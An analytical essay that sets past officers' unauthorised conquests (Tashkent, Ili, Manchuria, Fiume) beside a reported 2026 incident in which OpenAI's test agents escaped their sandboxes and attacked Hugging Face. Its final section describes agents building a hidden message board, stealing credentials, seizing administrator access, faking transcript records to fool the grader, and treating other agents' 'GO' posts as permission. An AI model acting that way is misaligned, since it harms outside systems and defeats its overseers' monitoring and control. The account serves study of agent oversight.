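Morrison also argues that the government in Saint Petersburg controlled its officers through supplies. A steppe expedition needed thousands of camels and tonnes of provisions, and officials usually costed it in minute detail before it went ahead. An officer first proposed an expedition to Khiva, another Central Asian khanate, in 1835, but it did not set out until 1839, and collecting the camels alone took 18 months. In 1859 the tsar's advisers would not approve an attack on the Kokandian fortress of Pishpek until they had a survey and detailed estimates. Morrison infers from this that almost every Russian advance in Central Asia needed approval from Saint Petersburg.

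That is convincing for the march to Aulie-Ata, which used 4,000 camels, but less so for what followed. The government had already paid to place a supplied army at Aulie-Ata, and Chimkent and Tashkent were each within 160 km of a base Cherniaev held by the time he attacked them. He set out for Tashkent less than a week after taking Chimkent, so nobody in Saint Petersburg can have approved a budget for that assault. Ministers could decide whether a campaign started by controlling its supplies, but they had much less say over where it stopped.

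On Chimkent, the documents mostly support Morrison. Miliutin was wrong to write that taking the city had never entered into the government's plans, since he had included it himself in January. Anderson accepts that Cherniaev's insubordination was mainly a matter of timing. But the timing was a real limit, and Cherniaev knew it. He had told his parents that Aulie-Ata was the last goal for the year, and he took Chimkent on his own responsibility, which he would not have needed to do if he had been ordered to take it.

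The failed assault on Tashkent is much closer to plain overreach. Cherniaev had told Duhamel that he did not intend to occupy the city, and Duhamel, who had defended him over Chimkent, wrote that Cherniaev had no authority to attack it. Miliutin's note leaving the border to Cherniaev does not show that the assault was authorised, because Miliutin wrote it a month later and was discussing a line somewhere short of Tashkent.

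The successful attack on Tashkent in 1865 was only partly authorised. Cherniaev had been given a goal that probably required force, but Kryzhanovskii's instruction did not cancel the order to wait for reinforcements, and Cherniaev admitted in his report of 2 May that he had not waited. Morrison describes the march as a reconnaissance in name only, and reports evidence that Cherniaev hurried because he did not want to share the glory with Kryzhanovskii. Morrison concludes that Cherniaev determined the timetable of Russian expansion but not its general direction.

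This is a fair summary of the evidence, but the timing of Russia's expansion is hard to separate from its direction. Suzaq had moved Gorchakov towards an advance he had been resisting. In 1865 the stated policy was a vassal state, but Russia ended up with a province. Morrison thinks Russia would have attacked Tashkent sooner or later anyway. He may be right, but the foreign and finance ministers had delayed an advance before, and Cherniaev acted before they could do so again.

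Morrison also warns against trusting what the ministers said afterwards. The story of an uncontrollable officer let them escape blame by claiming that Russia had been drawn helplessly into one conquest after another. In memoirs written decades later, Miliutin blamed the attack on Tashkent on Cherniaev's ambition. The interior minister was puzzled in his diary mainly because he did not sit on the committee for Central Asia. Cherniaev had his own reputation to protect, and kept copies of letters that seemed to justify him.

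The convenient story may still be true. Gorchakov and Miliutin complained about Cherniaev in internal papers while they still hoped to hold him back. Anderson and Morrison both think Gorchakov was sincere when he promised that the advance would stop. The evidence suggests that the government was divided and had not made up its mind, and it gives little support to the idea that ministers jointly planned to use Cherniaev as an excuse.

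If the disobedience was partly due to vague delegation, replacing the officer could solve only part of the problem. Cherniaev's successor, General Romanovskii, used similar arguments to justify capturing the city of Khujand in 1866. Ministers also had to agree on whether they wanted another advance, and the government then had to say who would decide when the time was favourable. A telegraph line to the front would have brought Cherniaev answers sooner, but they might still have been contradictory. The war minister wanted to advance eventually, the foreign minister wanted to stop, and the tsar liked victories, so any success was likely to please at least one of them.

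An AI agent could be in a similar position if its user sets a goal and its operator forbids the only practical means of reaching it. An agent that broke the restriction would still have exceeded its authority, but investigators would need to examine the instructions as well as the agent.

The dispute hardly changes Anderson's statistics on its own. Reclassifying Tashkent as authorised would cut his 55 cases to 54 and leave the share at about 22%. The effect would be larger if many of the other cases also involved similarly vague orders from the capital.

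### Ili, the valley Russia gave back

In 1867 General Konstantin von Kaufman became governor-general of Russian Turkestan, which now included Tashkent. He had assured the tsar that he did not fear supervision. In 1868 he conquered the Khanate of Bukhara without authorisation, and when the government ordered him to return the territory, he refused.

In 1870 Kaufman proposed occupying the Ili valley, a fertile part of western China where a Muslim rebellion had broken Chinese control, and the government refused. In February 1871 he acknowledged in a letter to Miliutin that he had been categorically ordered not to conquer Chinese territory. In May he ordered the conquest anyway. His subordinate, General Kolpakovskii, crossed the border on 24 June with 1,850 men and ten days later declared the region annexed "in perpetuity". The news took about three weeks to begin reaching Saint Petersburg. Kaufman's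 orders were explicit, so this is a much clearer case of disobedience than Tashkent.

The Russian government told China in September that it would return the valley once China had regained control of the surrounding region. By early 1878 the Chinese general Zuo Zongtang had done so. Russia then demanded concessions, and in the 1879 Treaty of Livadia a Chinese envoy granted it strategic mountain passes, five million roubles and new trading rights, against his government's explicit orders. Unlike the tsar after Chimkent, the Chinese court refused to accept what its agent had done, renouncing the treaty and sentencing the envoy to death.

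Both countries prepared for war. Russia had about 5,000 troops in the area and believed that China might have as many as 180,000. It had also just fought an expensive war against the Ottoman Empire. In 1879 Miliutin had opposed returning the valley, but by October 1880 he thought that Russia absolutely had to avoid a war over it. In a new treaty in February 1881, Russia agreed to return Ili for nine million roubles and a small strip of land in the west. It handed the valley over a year later, the only time it gave territory back during its conquest of Central Asia.

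Anderson pairs Ili with Tashkent because the empire, the region and most of the leaders were the same, while the geopolitical risk was very different. Russia kept Tashkent, which no strong power would fight for, and returned the Ili valley, which China would fight for. The comparison supports his theory, but risk is not the whole explanation. Russia first promised to return Ili in 1871, when China was in no position to threaten it, so the danger of war better explains why Russia kept the promise than why it made it. If Morrison is right, the government had also wanted Tashkent more than Ili beforehand. The War Ministry had been interested in Tashkent for years, whereas Saint Petersburg had expressly refused to occupy Ili.

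Kaufman remained governor-general until he died in May 1882. His replacement was Cherniaev.

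## Japan in Manchuria and Italy at Fiume

In 1864 Miliutin complained that his instructions reached the steppe too late. Ministers in Rome in 1919 and in Tokyo in 1931 could send orders by telegram within hours, but soldiers still defied them and took foreign territory. Japan kept Manchuria, in north-eastern China, but Italy refused Fiume, an Adriatic port that is now Rijeka in Croatia, and eventually used its navy to drive out the Italians who had seized it.

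In *Inadvertent Expansion*, Anderson blames the loss of control in both cases on poor relations between civilian governments and their armed forces. He argues that Italy gave up Fiume because keeping it risked trouble with other countries, while keeping Manchuria turned out to carry little such risk. The evidence for the loss of control is strong, but his explanation of the two outcomes is less secure because Tokyo also tried to stop its army and failed.

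### The plot in Manchuria

Manchuria covered about 985,000 square kilometres and had 30 million people. Since defeating Russia in 1905, Japan had held a small leased territory on the coast and the South Manchuria Railway. The Kwantung Army, a garrison of 10,400 men, guarded both. Zhang Xueliang, the Chinese ruler of the region, had about 250,000 soldiers.

Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, a Kwantung Army staff officer, expected an apocalyptic war between Japan and the West and wanted Manchuria's resources for it. He and his colleague Itagaki Seishiro began serious planning in 1929. Because Zhang's forces were much larger, they designed a series of operations, each triggering the next, to make the invasion hard to stop once it started. According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, Ishiwara said in May 1931 that the army could create a pretext and "force the nation to go along".

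At least 26 officers helped plan the invasion or knew about it, and the secret leaked. On 4 September a telegram warned the Foreign Ministry that young officers were plotting to attack the Chinese army. A week later Emperor Hirohito questioned the war minister, General Minami Jiro, about discipline, and Minami assured him that things were under control. On 15 September the Japanese consul general in Mukden (now Shenyang) reported that the Kwantung Army was assembling troops and bringing out munitions.

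The War Ministry sent Major General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu of the General Staff to stop any plot. An accomplice at army headquarters in Tokyo then cabled the conspirators: "Plot discovered. Tatekawa coming; strike first to avoid implicating him." They brought the invasion forward from 27 to 18 September, the day Tatekawa was due to arrive. Itagaki had Tatekawa taken to a restaurant, where he eventually passed out.

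At 10.20 that night a bomb planted by a Kwantung Army lieutenant exploded on the railway just north of Mukden. The conspirators blamed Chinese soldiers, and a Japanese battalion attacked Zhang's barracks, which housed up to 10,000 men. Zhang had recently ordered his troops not to use force against the Japanese in any circumstances, and the barracks fell within a few hours. By three o'clock the next afternoon the Kwantung Army held both Mukden and Changchun, at the northern end of the line.

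### Tokyo tries to limit the fighting

The cabinet met at 8 a.m. on 19 September and agreed to contain the fighting. Prime Minister Wakatsuki Reijiro wanted to send the Kwantung Army's commander immediate instructions not to widen the conflict. Minami relayed the order at 6 p.m., three hours after Changchun fell.

The cables caused little of the delay. *90 years ago today.... (9-18-31)*, a collection of American diplomatic telegrams, includes one that the ambassador in Tokyo sent at noon that day and Washington received a few hours later. The Japanese Foreign Office had told his embassy that the affair seemed to be a minor clash. In another telegram, the American minister in China passed on a report that the Japanese military was "completely out of hand" and that the consul general could do nothing.

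The Kwantung Army had asked the Japanese army in Korea for reinforcements four hours after the explosion. Troops there began mobilising at once, but they needed the emperor's sanction to cross the border. On 21 September their commander, General Hayashi Senjuro, sent them into Manchuria without it. The next day the cabinet agreed to pay for the operation, and the emperor approved it after the fact. Hayashi did not face a court martial, although the army's 1881 penal code, quoted in *Let the Commander Respond* (Orbach and Bohrer, 2023), prescribed death for a commander who arbitrarily moved troops outside his authority, unless this was unavoidable.

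On 23 September the cabinet ordered the Kwantung Army to stay out of northern Manchuria, where the Soviet Union operated a railway. The cabinet managed to block an early move on the northern city of Harbin, but in mid-November the army took Tsitsihar, also in the north. In October Wakatsuki had told a court secretary that he kept asking Minami to control the troops, and that army officials ignored the order "whenever they find it convenient".

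His cabinet fell on 12 December, having lost the confidence of the imperial court. The next day Inukai Tsuyoshi, the leader of the opposition, formed a government more willing to expand in Manchuria. The Kwantung Army completed its occupation of the south in early January and took Harbin on 5 February. On 1 March 1932 Japan's conquest ended with the proclamation of Manchukuo, a nominally independent state under the army's control.

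Inukai worried about foreign reactions and put off recognising Manchukuo. He also tried to bring the military under stricter civilian control, and in May a group of young army and navy officers killed him for it. Japan recognised Manchukuo in September. The killing helps at most to explain the recognition. It can't explain why Tokyo accepted the conquest, which was complete more than two months before the assassination.

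### Sending an order and enforcing it

The government in Tokyo could telegraph the Kwantung Army to halt. If the army ignored the telegram, the cabinet had to rely on someone else with the authority and the will to remove or punish the officers, because under the Japanese constitution the armed forces answered to the emperor. Field armies also had wide freedom in planning and carrying out operations.

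In an interview with the Meiji at 150 Podcast (2019), the historian Danny Orbach traces this arrangement to Yamagata Aritomo, a founder of the modern Japanese army. In 1874 a commander had sailed to Taiwan with his troops after the government cancelled the expedition. Yamagata blamed improper ties between politicians and officers, and tried to prevent them by making the chief of staff responsible directly to the emperor. The model was Prussian, but German emperors settled disputes between the army and the government. Orbach says Japanese emperors generally did not, so nobody could break a deadlock.

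Hirohito made some effort to restrain the army. He questioned Minami before the invasion, supported the cabinet's attempt to contain it, and told Inukai to stop the army from meddling in politics. But because his wish for restraint was only general, officers could easily claim to serve him better than his ministers did.

The cabinet couldn't easily replace the war minister with someone tougher either. By law, the military had to approve whoever took the post, and an army or navy minister could bring down the government by resigning.

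The officers, by contrast, could rely on their own men. Army regulations required a soldier to obey his superiors even when an order was illegal, and made only the person who gave it criminally responsible. Orbach and Bohrer call this a "paradox of obedience", because strict obedience within units let officers use those units against the state's wishes. Much of their evidence comes from the trials after an attempted coup in 1936, where several sergeants and corporals testified that they had to obey even orders to attack the government. That evidence doesn't establish how many ordinary soldiers in Manchuria knew in 1931 that Tokyo wanted them to stop.

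Ishiwara and Itagaki also had good reason to expect leniency. In 1928 other Kwantung Army officers had assassinated Zhang Xueliang's father, the warlord Zhang Zuolin, without the government's knowledge. The prime minister tried to court-martial the ringleader, but the army refused to expose its own indiscipline and quietly retired the officer instead. Military courts tended to be lenient with officers who had acted from "pure motives", meaning patriotism and loyalty to the emperor. After the invasion of Manchuria, the army rewarded the conspirators. Ishiwara received a decoration and early promotion, and Itagaki later served as war minister.

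Anderson also argues that the Kwantung Army had a large information advantage. Japanese consulates in Manchuria had few staff and often depended on the army for news, and the railway's managers sympathised with the officers. Once the fighting began, the army could therefore present its attacks as self-defence. Before the invasion, however, the emperor, the foreign minister and the war minister had received warnings. They knew much more about the plot than the government in Saint Petersburg had known about Cherniaev's assaults, but they mainly lacked the means to stop it. The telegraph even helped the plotters, who learned from Tokyo that Tatekawa was coming.

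This separates a principal's ignorance from his inability to act, which the principal-agent account tends to treat as one problem. Better reporting helps a principal who would act if he knew what was happening, but does little for one who knows and can't act. The distinction also applies to AI agents, because an operator who can send an agent a new instruction may not be able to cut off its access if it carries on.

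### What the army's leaders knew

Accounts differ on whether senior officers in Tokyo were deceived. Orbach and Bohrer write that the Kwantung Army officers defied explicit instructions from the prime minister and the chief of the general staff. *On the Contemporary Relevance of the Manchurian Incident* likewise describes the action as unauthorised by the high command. But *Japan Begins the March to Disaster* holds that Minami probably knew of the plot and approved it, and that he sent Tatekawa to forestall action by the emperor. In Anderson's account, Minami sympathised with the army's aims but was willing to restrain its radicals and felt bound by the emperor's wishes.

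Tatekawa's role is also uncertain because nobody knows exactly how much he knew about the plot, according to the notes to *Inadvertent Expansion*, which cite the historians Yoshihashi, Ogata and Seki. The sender of the cable from Tokyo may have regarded him as a friend, since the cable urged the plotters to strike before his arrival could implicate him. Tatekawa also did not deliver his message before dinner, as an officer who urgently wanted to prevent an invasion might have done. Neither point proves that he knew what would happen that night.

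There is better evidence that the plotters had sympathisers at the centre. Besides the accomplice who sent the warning, some members of the General Staff backed the pamphlets and speaking tours that built public support for action in Manchuria. According to the judgment of the Tokyo war crimes tribunal (IMTFE), army leaders often invited the nationalist ideologue Okawa Shumei to lecture at General Staff meetings, and he became close to Itagaki. These links help explain why the plotters expected support, but officers who wanted Japan to expand in Manchuria had not necessarily approved this invasion.

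If Minami approved the invasion beforehand, Manchuria was an authorised conquest by Anderson's rule, and Anderson's dataset would lose its most important example of an unauthorised conquest that happened despite a working telegraph. On the evidence here, Minami's approval is possible but unproven. He relayed the cabinet's orders to stop, but he might have done that even if he secretly supported the plot.

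### D'Annunzio's march on Fiume

Fiume was a city of about 50,000 people in the former Austro-Hungarian Empire. Italian, American, British and French troops occupied it after the First World War. Italians were the largest group in the city, but Slavs outnumbered them if the suburb of Susak was included. The Allies had not promised Fiume to Italy when it entered the war, and President Woodrow Wilson refused to let Italy have it. Italy had lost 462,000 dead in the war, and many Italians took the refusal as a national humiliation.

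By May 1919 nationalists had recruited Gabriele D'Annunzio, Italy's most famous writer and a war veteran, to lead a march on Fiume. Rumours of the plan reached Rome that summer, and the prime minister, Francesco Nitti, repeatedly told his generals in the region to avoid rash action.

D'Annunzio set off from Ronchi, about 100 km from Fiume, at midnight on 11 September with 186 soldiers. Along the road he met troops with orders to stop him, and even to fire on him. Most of them cheered him instead, and many joined his column, according to *Inadvertent Expansion*, which cites the historian Dennison Rusinow. He reached Fiume the next morning with at least 2,000 men. The general commanding the Italian forces there begged him to turn back, then let him in. D'Annunzio took the city without any deaths and proclaimed its annexation to Italy that evening.

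The agents who failed Nitti were mostly the soldiers on the road to Fiume and the general at its gates, since D'Annunzio was not a serving commander whom Rome had sent to the frontier. Nitti had expected D'Annunzio to try something, but not that thousands of troops would defect. As in Japan, the armed forces answered to the monarch under the constitution. Soldiers were also angry about the peace settlement and about a rapid demobilisation that had cut the army from 3.8 million to 1.6 million men in seven months and suspended promotions.

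Nitti condemned the seizure in parliament on 13 September and ordered a blockade five days later. He softened it within days because he feared a public backlash, and deserters kept slipping through. At its peak D'Annunzio's force had as many as 9,000 men, and he had to turn others away because he had nowhere to house them.

On 25 September the king held a privy council that included leading politicians and the most senior military commanders. The council unanimously opposed the seizure. Nitti then called an election for November, in which the nationalist party won only a few seats. Months of negotiation with D'Annunzio followed. Nitti resigned in June 1920. In November his successor, Giovanni Giolitti, signed the Treaty of Rapallo with Yugoslavia, making Fiume an independent state. The Italian parliament approved the treaty by a large majority.

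D'Annunzio refused to leave. Giolitti sent him an ultimatum on 20 December, D'Annunzio declared war on Italy the next day, and Italian forces attacked on Christmas Eve. Giolitti had chosen that date to reduce press attention, according to the biographer Lucy Hughes-Hallett, whom Anderson cites. After a few dozen casualties on both sides, the cruiser *Andrea Doria* fired two shells at D'Annunzio's palace on 26 December, and he soon gave up the city. He was still so popular that the government did not punish him.

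### Why Rome refused and Tokyo accepted

Anderson's explanation fits Fiume well. Italy owed its wartime allies $3.5 billion and still depended on American credit. Nitti, a trained economist, understood the consequences of a break with Washington. According to the historian Michael Ledeen, he at first thought D'Annunzio's seizure of the city might strengthen his position in the negotiations. But Wilson would not give way, and in December 1919 Britain, France and the United States jointly called for an independent Fiume. Italy annexed the city in 1924, after Yugoslavia agreed, which suggests that foreign opposition had been the main obstacle.

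Wakatsuki had similar fears. Japan was vulnerable to sanctions because its trade had averaged about 35% of gross domestic product over the previous decade. He warned his cabinet in October that the country would end up isolated. The Soviet Union was another worry, since the Red Army had routed Zhang's forces in 1929. None of these dangers materialised. Zhang's army put up little resistance, the Soviet Union proposed a non-aggression pact in December, and the Western powers did little. By the time Inukai took office, the case for withdrawal was much weaker.

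Wakatsuki's cabinet tried to stop the conquest when the risk seemed greatest, and the army carried on. Foreign risk therefore explains what ministers in both capitals wanted, but not why only Rome got its way. Anderson's statistics also count Manchuria as a high-risk territory, while his chapter on the case stresses that the risk proved manageable. Both can be true, but ministers discovered that the risk was manageable largely because the Kwantung Army kept advancing against their orders. The disobedience may even have reduced the danger, because Britain and the United States realised within days that Tokyo had lost control of its army, and Anderson thinks this probably softened their response.

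Orbach gives more weight to fear of the army. In Harvard GSAS's profile *Danny Orbach*, he says Japanese politicians were so afraid of upsetting the army that they could not make diplomatic concessions. An ultranationalist had shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi in November 1930, and Hamaguchi died the following year. In October 1931 the authorities uncovered an army plot to overthrow the government and kill Wakatsuki and his foreign minister. There were also rumours that the Kwantung Army might break away from Japan.

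Italian ministers were afraid too. The authorities had broken up a nationalist coup plot in June 1919, and there were rumours that assassins were coming from Fiume to kill Nitti and his foreign minister. Fear alone therefore can't explain the different outcomes, although it was probably stronger in Tokyo, where a prime minister had just died of his wounds.

The two cases differ more clearly in public opinion. The press in both countries celebrated the men who had disobeyed, but two months after the seizure of Fiume, Nitti took Italy's election result as a mandate against adventures. In Japan, Wakatsuki's party lost 127 seats and its majority in February 1932. That result shows how popular the conquest had become by the time the war had been won with little loss, but it can't have caused the change of government, because his cabinet had already fallen in December.

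Sympathisers in the government and high command may matter most. Nitti had the king and the most senior commanders on his side, while D'Annunzio's military support came mainly from the lower ranks and officers near Fiume. In Tokyo, the plotters had friends in army headquarters, and the war minister shared many of their aims. Wakatsuki would have needed army headquarters and the war ministry to discipline the Kwantung Army.

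Even with the support of senior commanders, Rome did not gain control straight away. The troops who let D'Annunzio pass in 1919 had clear orders to stop him, and the blockade leaked for months. By the time Giolitti used force, D'Annunzio's appeal had faded, the nationalists had lost an election, and parliament had approved a treaty. Those changes probably made soldiers more willing to fire on other Italians, though foreign pressure also gave Rome a reason to keep trying until they would.

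Two cases are too few to show how much each cause contributed, especially when they differed so much in scale. The port of Fiume covered about 30 square kilometres. Its occupiers could not expand far beyond it, and the Italian government took 15 months to recover it. Manchuria was more than 30,000 times larger, and the Kwantung Army occupied its main cities within five months.

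## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took more than a week to learn that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By comparison, the cabinet in Tokyo knew by the next morning that its army was fighting in Manchuria. OpenAI had set the agents a security test, which each was to work on alone in a sandbox without internet access.

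Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of the agents wrote that they had no authority to do so. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a longer technical report the company published with it, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with the AI safety group Redwood Research. The accounts agree on most of the events but differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face and whether any of them managed to falsify the records of their own actions.

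### The assignment

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent has to break into a target program through a known flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough for them to run for days.

About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

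OpenAI wanted to measure the most these models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. It turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking, and left out the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that it uses for customers.

OpenAI authorised each agent to attack its own target through the specified flaw, using the tools in its sandbox. The agents could also install software packages from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI did not authorise them to go on the internet, work with agents on other tasks, get the flag by another route, or attack anything except their own targets.

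OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so outsiders can't check how it worded these limits. According to METR, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. METR's summary mentions no explicit ban on contacting other agents. OpenAI seems to have relied on not giving these agents a tool for doing so.

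The agents' permissions let them do more than they were authorised to do. The access they needed to install packages also let them leave text on Artifactory, where other agents could read it. They could therefore exchange messages without breaking a technical barrier, although they later broke several.

### From the first note to public disclosure

On 12 May, two months before the intrusion, an agent in a training run had a task that depended on a file it could not reach. It left the first note on Artifactory, asking any agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents began discovering notes like this the next day, and they gradually came to use the server as a message board. The following table is based mainly on OpenAI's technical report.

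| Date in 2026 | What the agents reached | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | The internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Administrator rights on Artifactory | Security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | No new system, but their traffic made Artifactory fail | OpenAI investigated and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages |
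| 8–10 July | The internet again, a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, and login credentials for Hugging Face accounts | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 11–13 July | Dozens of Hugging Face servers and four private code repositories | Hugging Face, which cut the agents off on 13 July |
| 19 July | Administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the tests |

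After the outage in early July, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted the tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for security incidents understood that the agents were communicating. By the next day, the agents had a new message board.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the intruder had obtained any OpenAI data. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, asking it to revoke some credentials that OpenAI staff had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was how OpenAI realised that the two companies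 were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

### Why the agents kept going

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

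Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's creators did not intend this, but they estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. (This is more than 22%, perhaps because OpenAI's grader also accepted flags obtained in other ways.) The agent that started the main message board on 8 July had one of these tasks. It worked out that the program discarded the only output the flaw affected, so the flaw could never reveal the flag. It then posted a request for ideas.

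OpenAI had accidentally set these agents a goal and forbidden every means of reaching it. Cherniaev's orders about Tashkent had created a similar problem. An agent in this position can stay within its authority only by stopping, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. OpenAI now says that an agent with a broken or impossible task should ask for clarification or stop, and is adding training that rewards this.

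The 93% probably overstates the effect of difficulty alone. Agents stop working once they solve their task, so those with impossible tasks had more time to find the message board. OpenAI also found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the board.

Impossible tasks were not enough on their own to cause the attack. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into outside systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. This suggests that the same impossible task leads to far less overreach in a different setting. The result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, and it does not show whether the instructions or the software mattered, because both changed together. The research model had also learned to probe beyond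 its limits during training, where doing so was sometimes rewarded.

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. Many of them therefore already had the answer, but they did not expect it to be enough. Some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check whether the agent had used the specified flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript showed that it had seen the flag another way.

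The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it had. The days the agents spent attacking Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

The agents' mistake was reasonable, since OpenAI's instructions said that other methods would fail. But it makes their conduct harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. They knew the rule and put much of their effort into appearing to have followed it.

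### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

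METR and OpenAI give different accounts of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had done so to obtain test solutions. In its August technical report, it still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked so that they could trick it.

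METR's evidence includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model labelled each agent's reasons, of which there could be several, from its chain of thought. It labelled 97 agents as seeking access to the grader or information about it, and 89 as seeking a solution or the records of earlier attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check the labels carefully, and it notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

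METR's explanation fits the other facts better, because the agents could already produce the flags and many were confident that no legitimate solution existed for them to steal. The two accounts also partly agree, since OpenAI accepted in its August summary that mistaken ideas about the grader kept many agents going. On either account, OpenAI had not authorised the agents to seek what they were after.

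METR and OpenAI also disagree about falsified records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, containing actions or results that an agent had deliberately faked. All the cases it found were small tests of the technique, and it saw no sign that an agent had managed to rewrite earlier parts of its transcript. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR found the fakes in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, and it thought a grading model would probably have read transcripts like these. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different log.

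According to METR, the agents wrote openly about deceiving the automated grader but very rarely about deceiving people. Napier, by contrast, had misled the superiors who read his dispatches. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI was using the grader to find out what its models could do, so an agent that fooled the grader would also have misled the company.

The investigators could not read most of the material themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to analyse it. METR saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule this out. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the AI analysis was "often missing key details". The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly reliable because it comes from a simple text search. The count of 700 attackers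 and the breakdown of motives are less certain because they depend on the model's judgement.

OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine, had the right to remove non-public information, and allowed them to quote only 30 excerpts from the chains of thought. One reader, commenting on the forum LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for these restrictions and called for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that some of its decisions about the text were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

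### Taking orders from other agents

Hundreds of agents were using the same systems, and some began to interfere with each other's work. To prevent this, they developed conventions such as posting HOLD, STOP, VETO or GO. A few became coordinators, and the most active of these was working on the same task as the board's founder but had a much larger budget. METR estimates that this coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was running. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it.

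Agents accepted these assignments even when they risked failing their own tasks. The coordinator had other agents recruit those with little budget left, for experiments that could ruin the recruits' chances of passing. One recruit wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to postpone the experiment, but another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it apparently agreed. The desire for a high score does not fully explain this behaviour, although many of the volunteers thought they were "poisoned" and had little to lose.

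OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems. It recognised that the user had asked it to attack the test target, not an outside company. It wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

OpenAI had authorised nothing new in the meantime. The GO came from another agent, which had no more right to attack Hugging Face than the first one did. The agents could use the board's conventions to decide whose turn it was to act, but this agent treated them as if they also made the action allowed.

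Other agents did something similar. According to METR, one had obtained credentials for a cloud service and noted that nobody on the board had posted a HOLD or forbidden their use. It concluded that it was free to find out what the credentials gave it access to. Another announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did.

On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. A signature could prove which agent had sent a GO, but not that the agent had the authority to give one.

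Messages on the board sometimes held agents back. One agent found that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into, and asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The first agent obeyed and did not send the email, but the agents continued hacking.

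It is not clear why the agents gave so much weight to messages from other agents. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and one researcher suggested to METR that this training could be the reason. METR did not have the scope to investigate. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

### Was it disobedience?

Reading the assignment too broadly does not explain the attack on Hugging Face. METR searched a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A broad reading is more plausible for the note of 12 May, when an agent was looking for a file it needed and had access that let it ask about it.

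Borrowed authority explains the behaviour of the agent that waited for a GO, but probably not that of most of the others. Only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's analysis gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. Some used the other agents as an excuse rather than a source of orders. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

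Even the agent that received the GO had already identified what its user wanted. Army regulations required the soldiers who followed Ishiwara into Manchuria to obey their officers, but OpenAI's agents had no such duty to each other.

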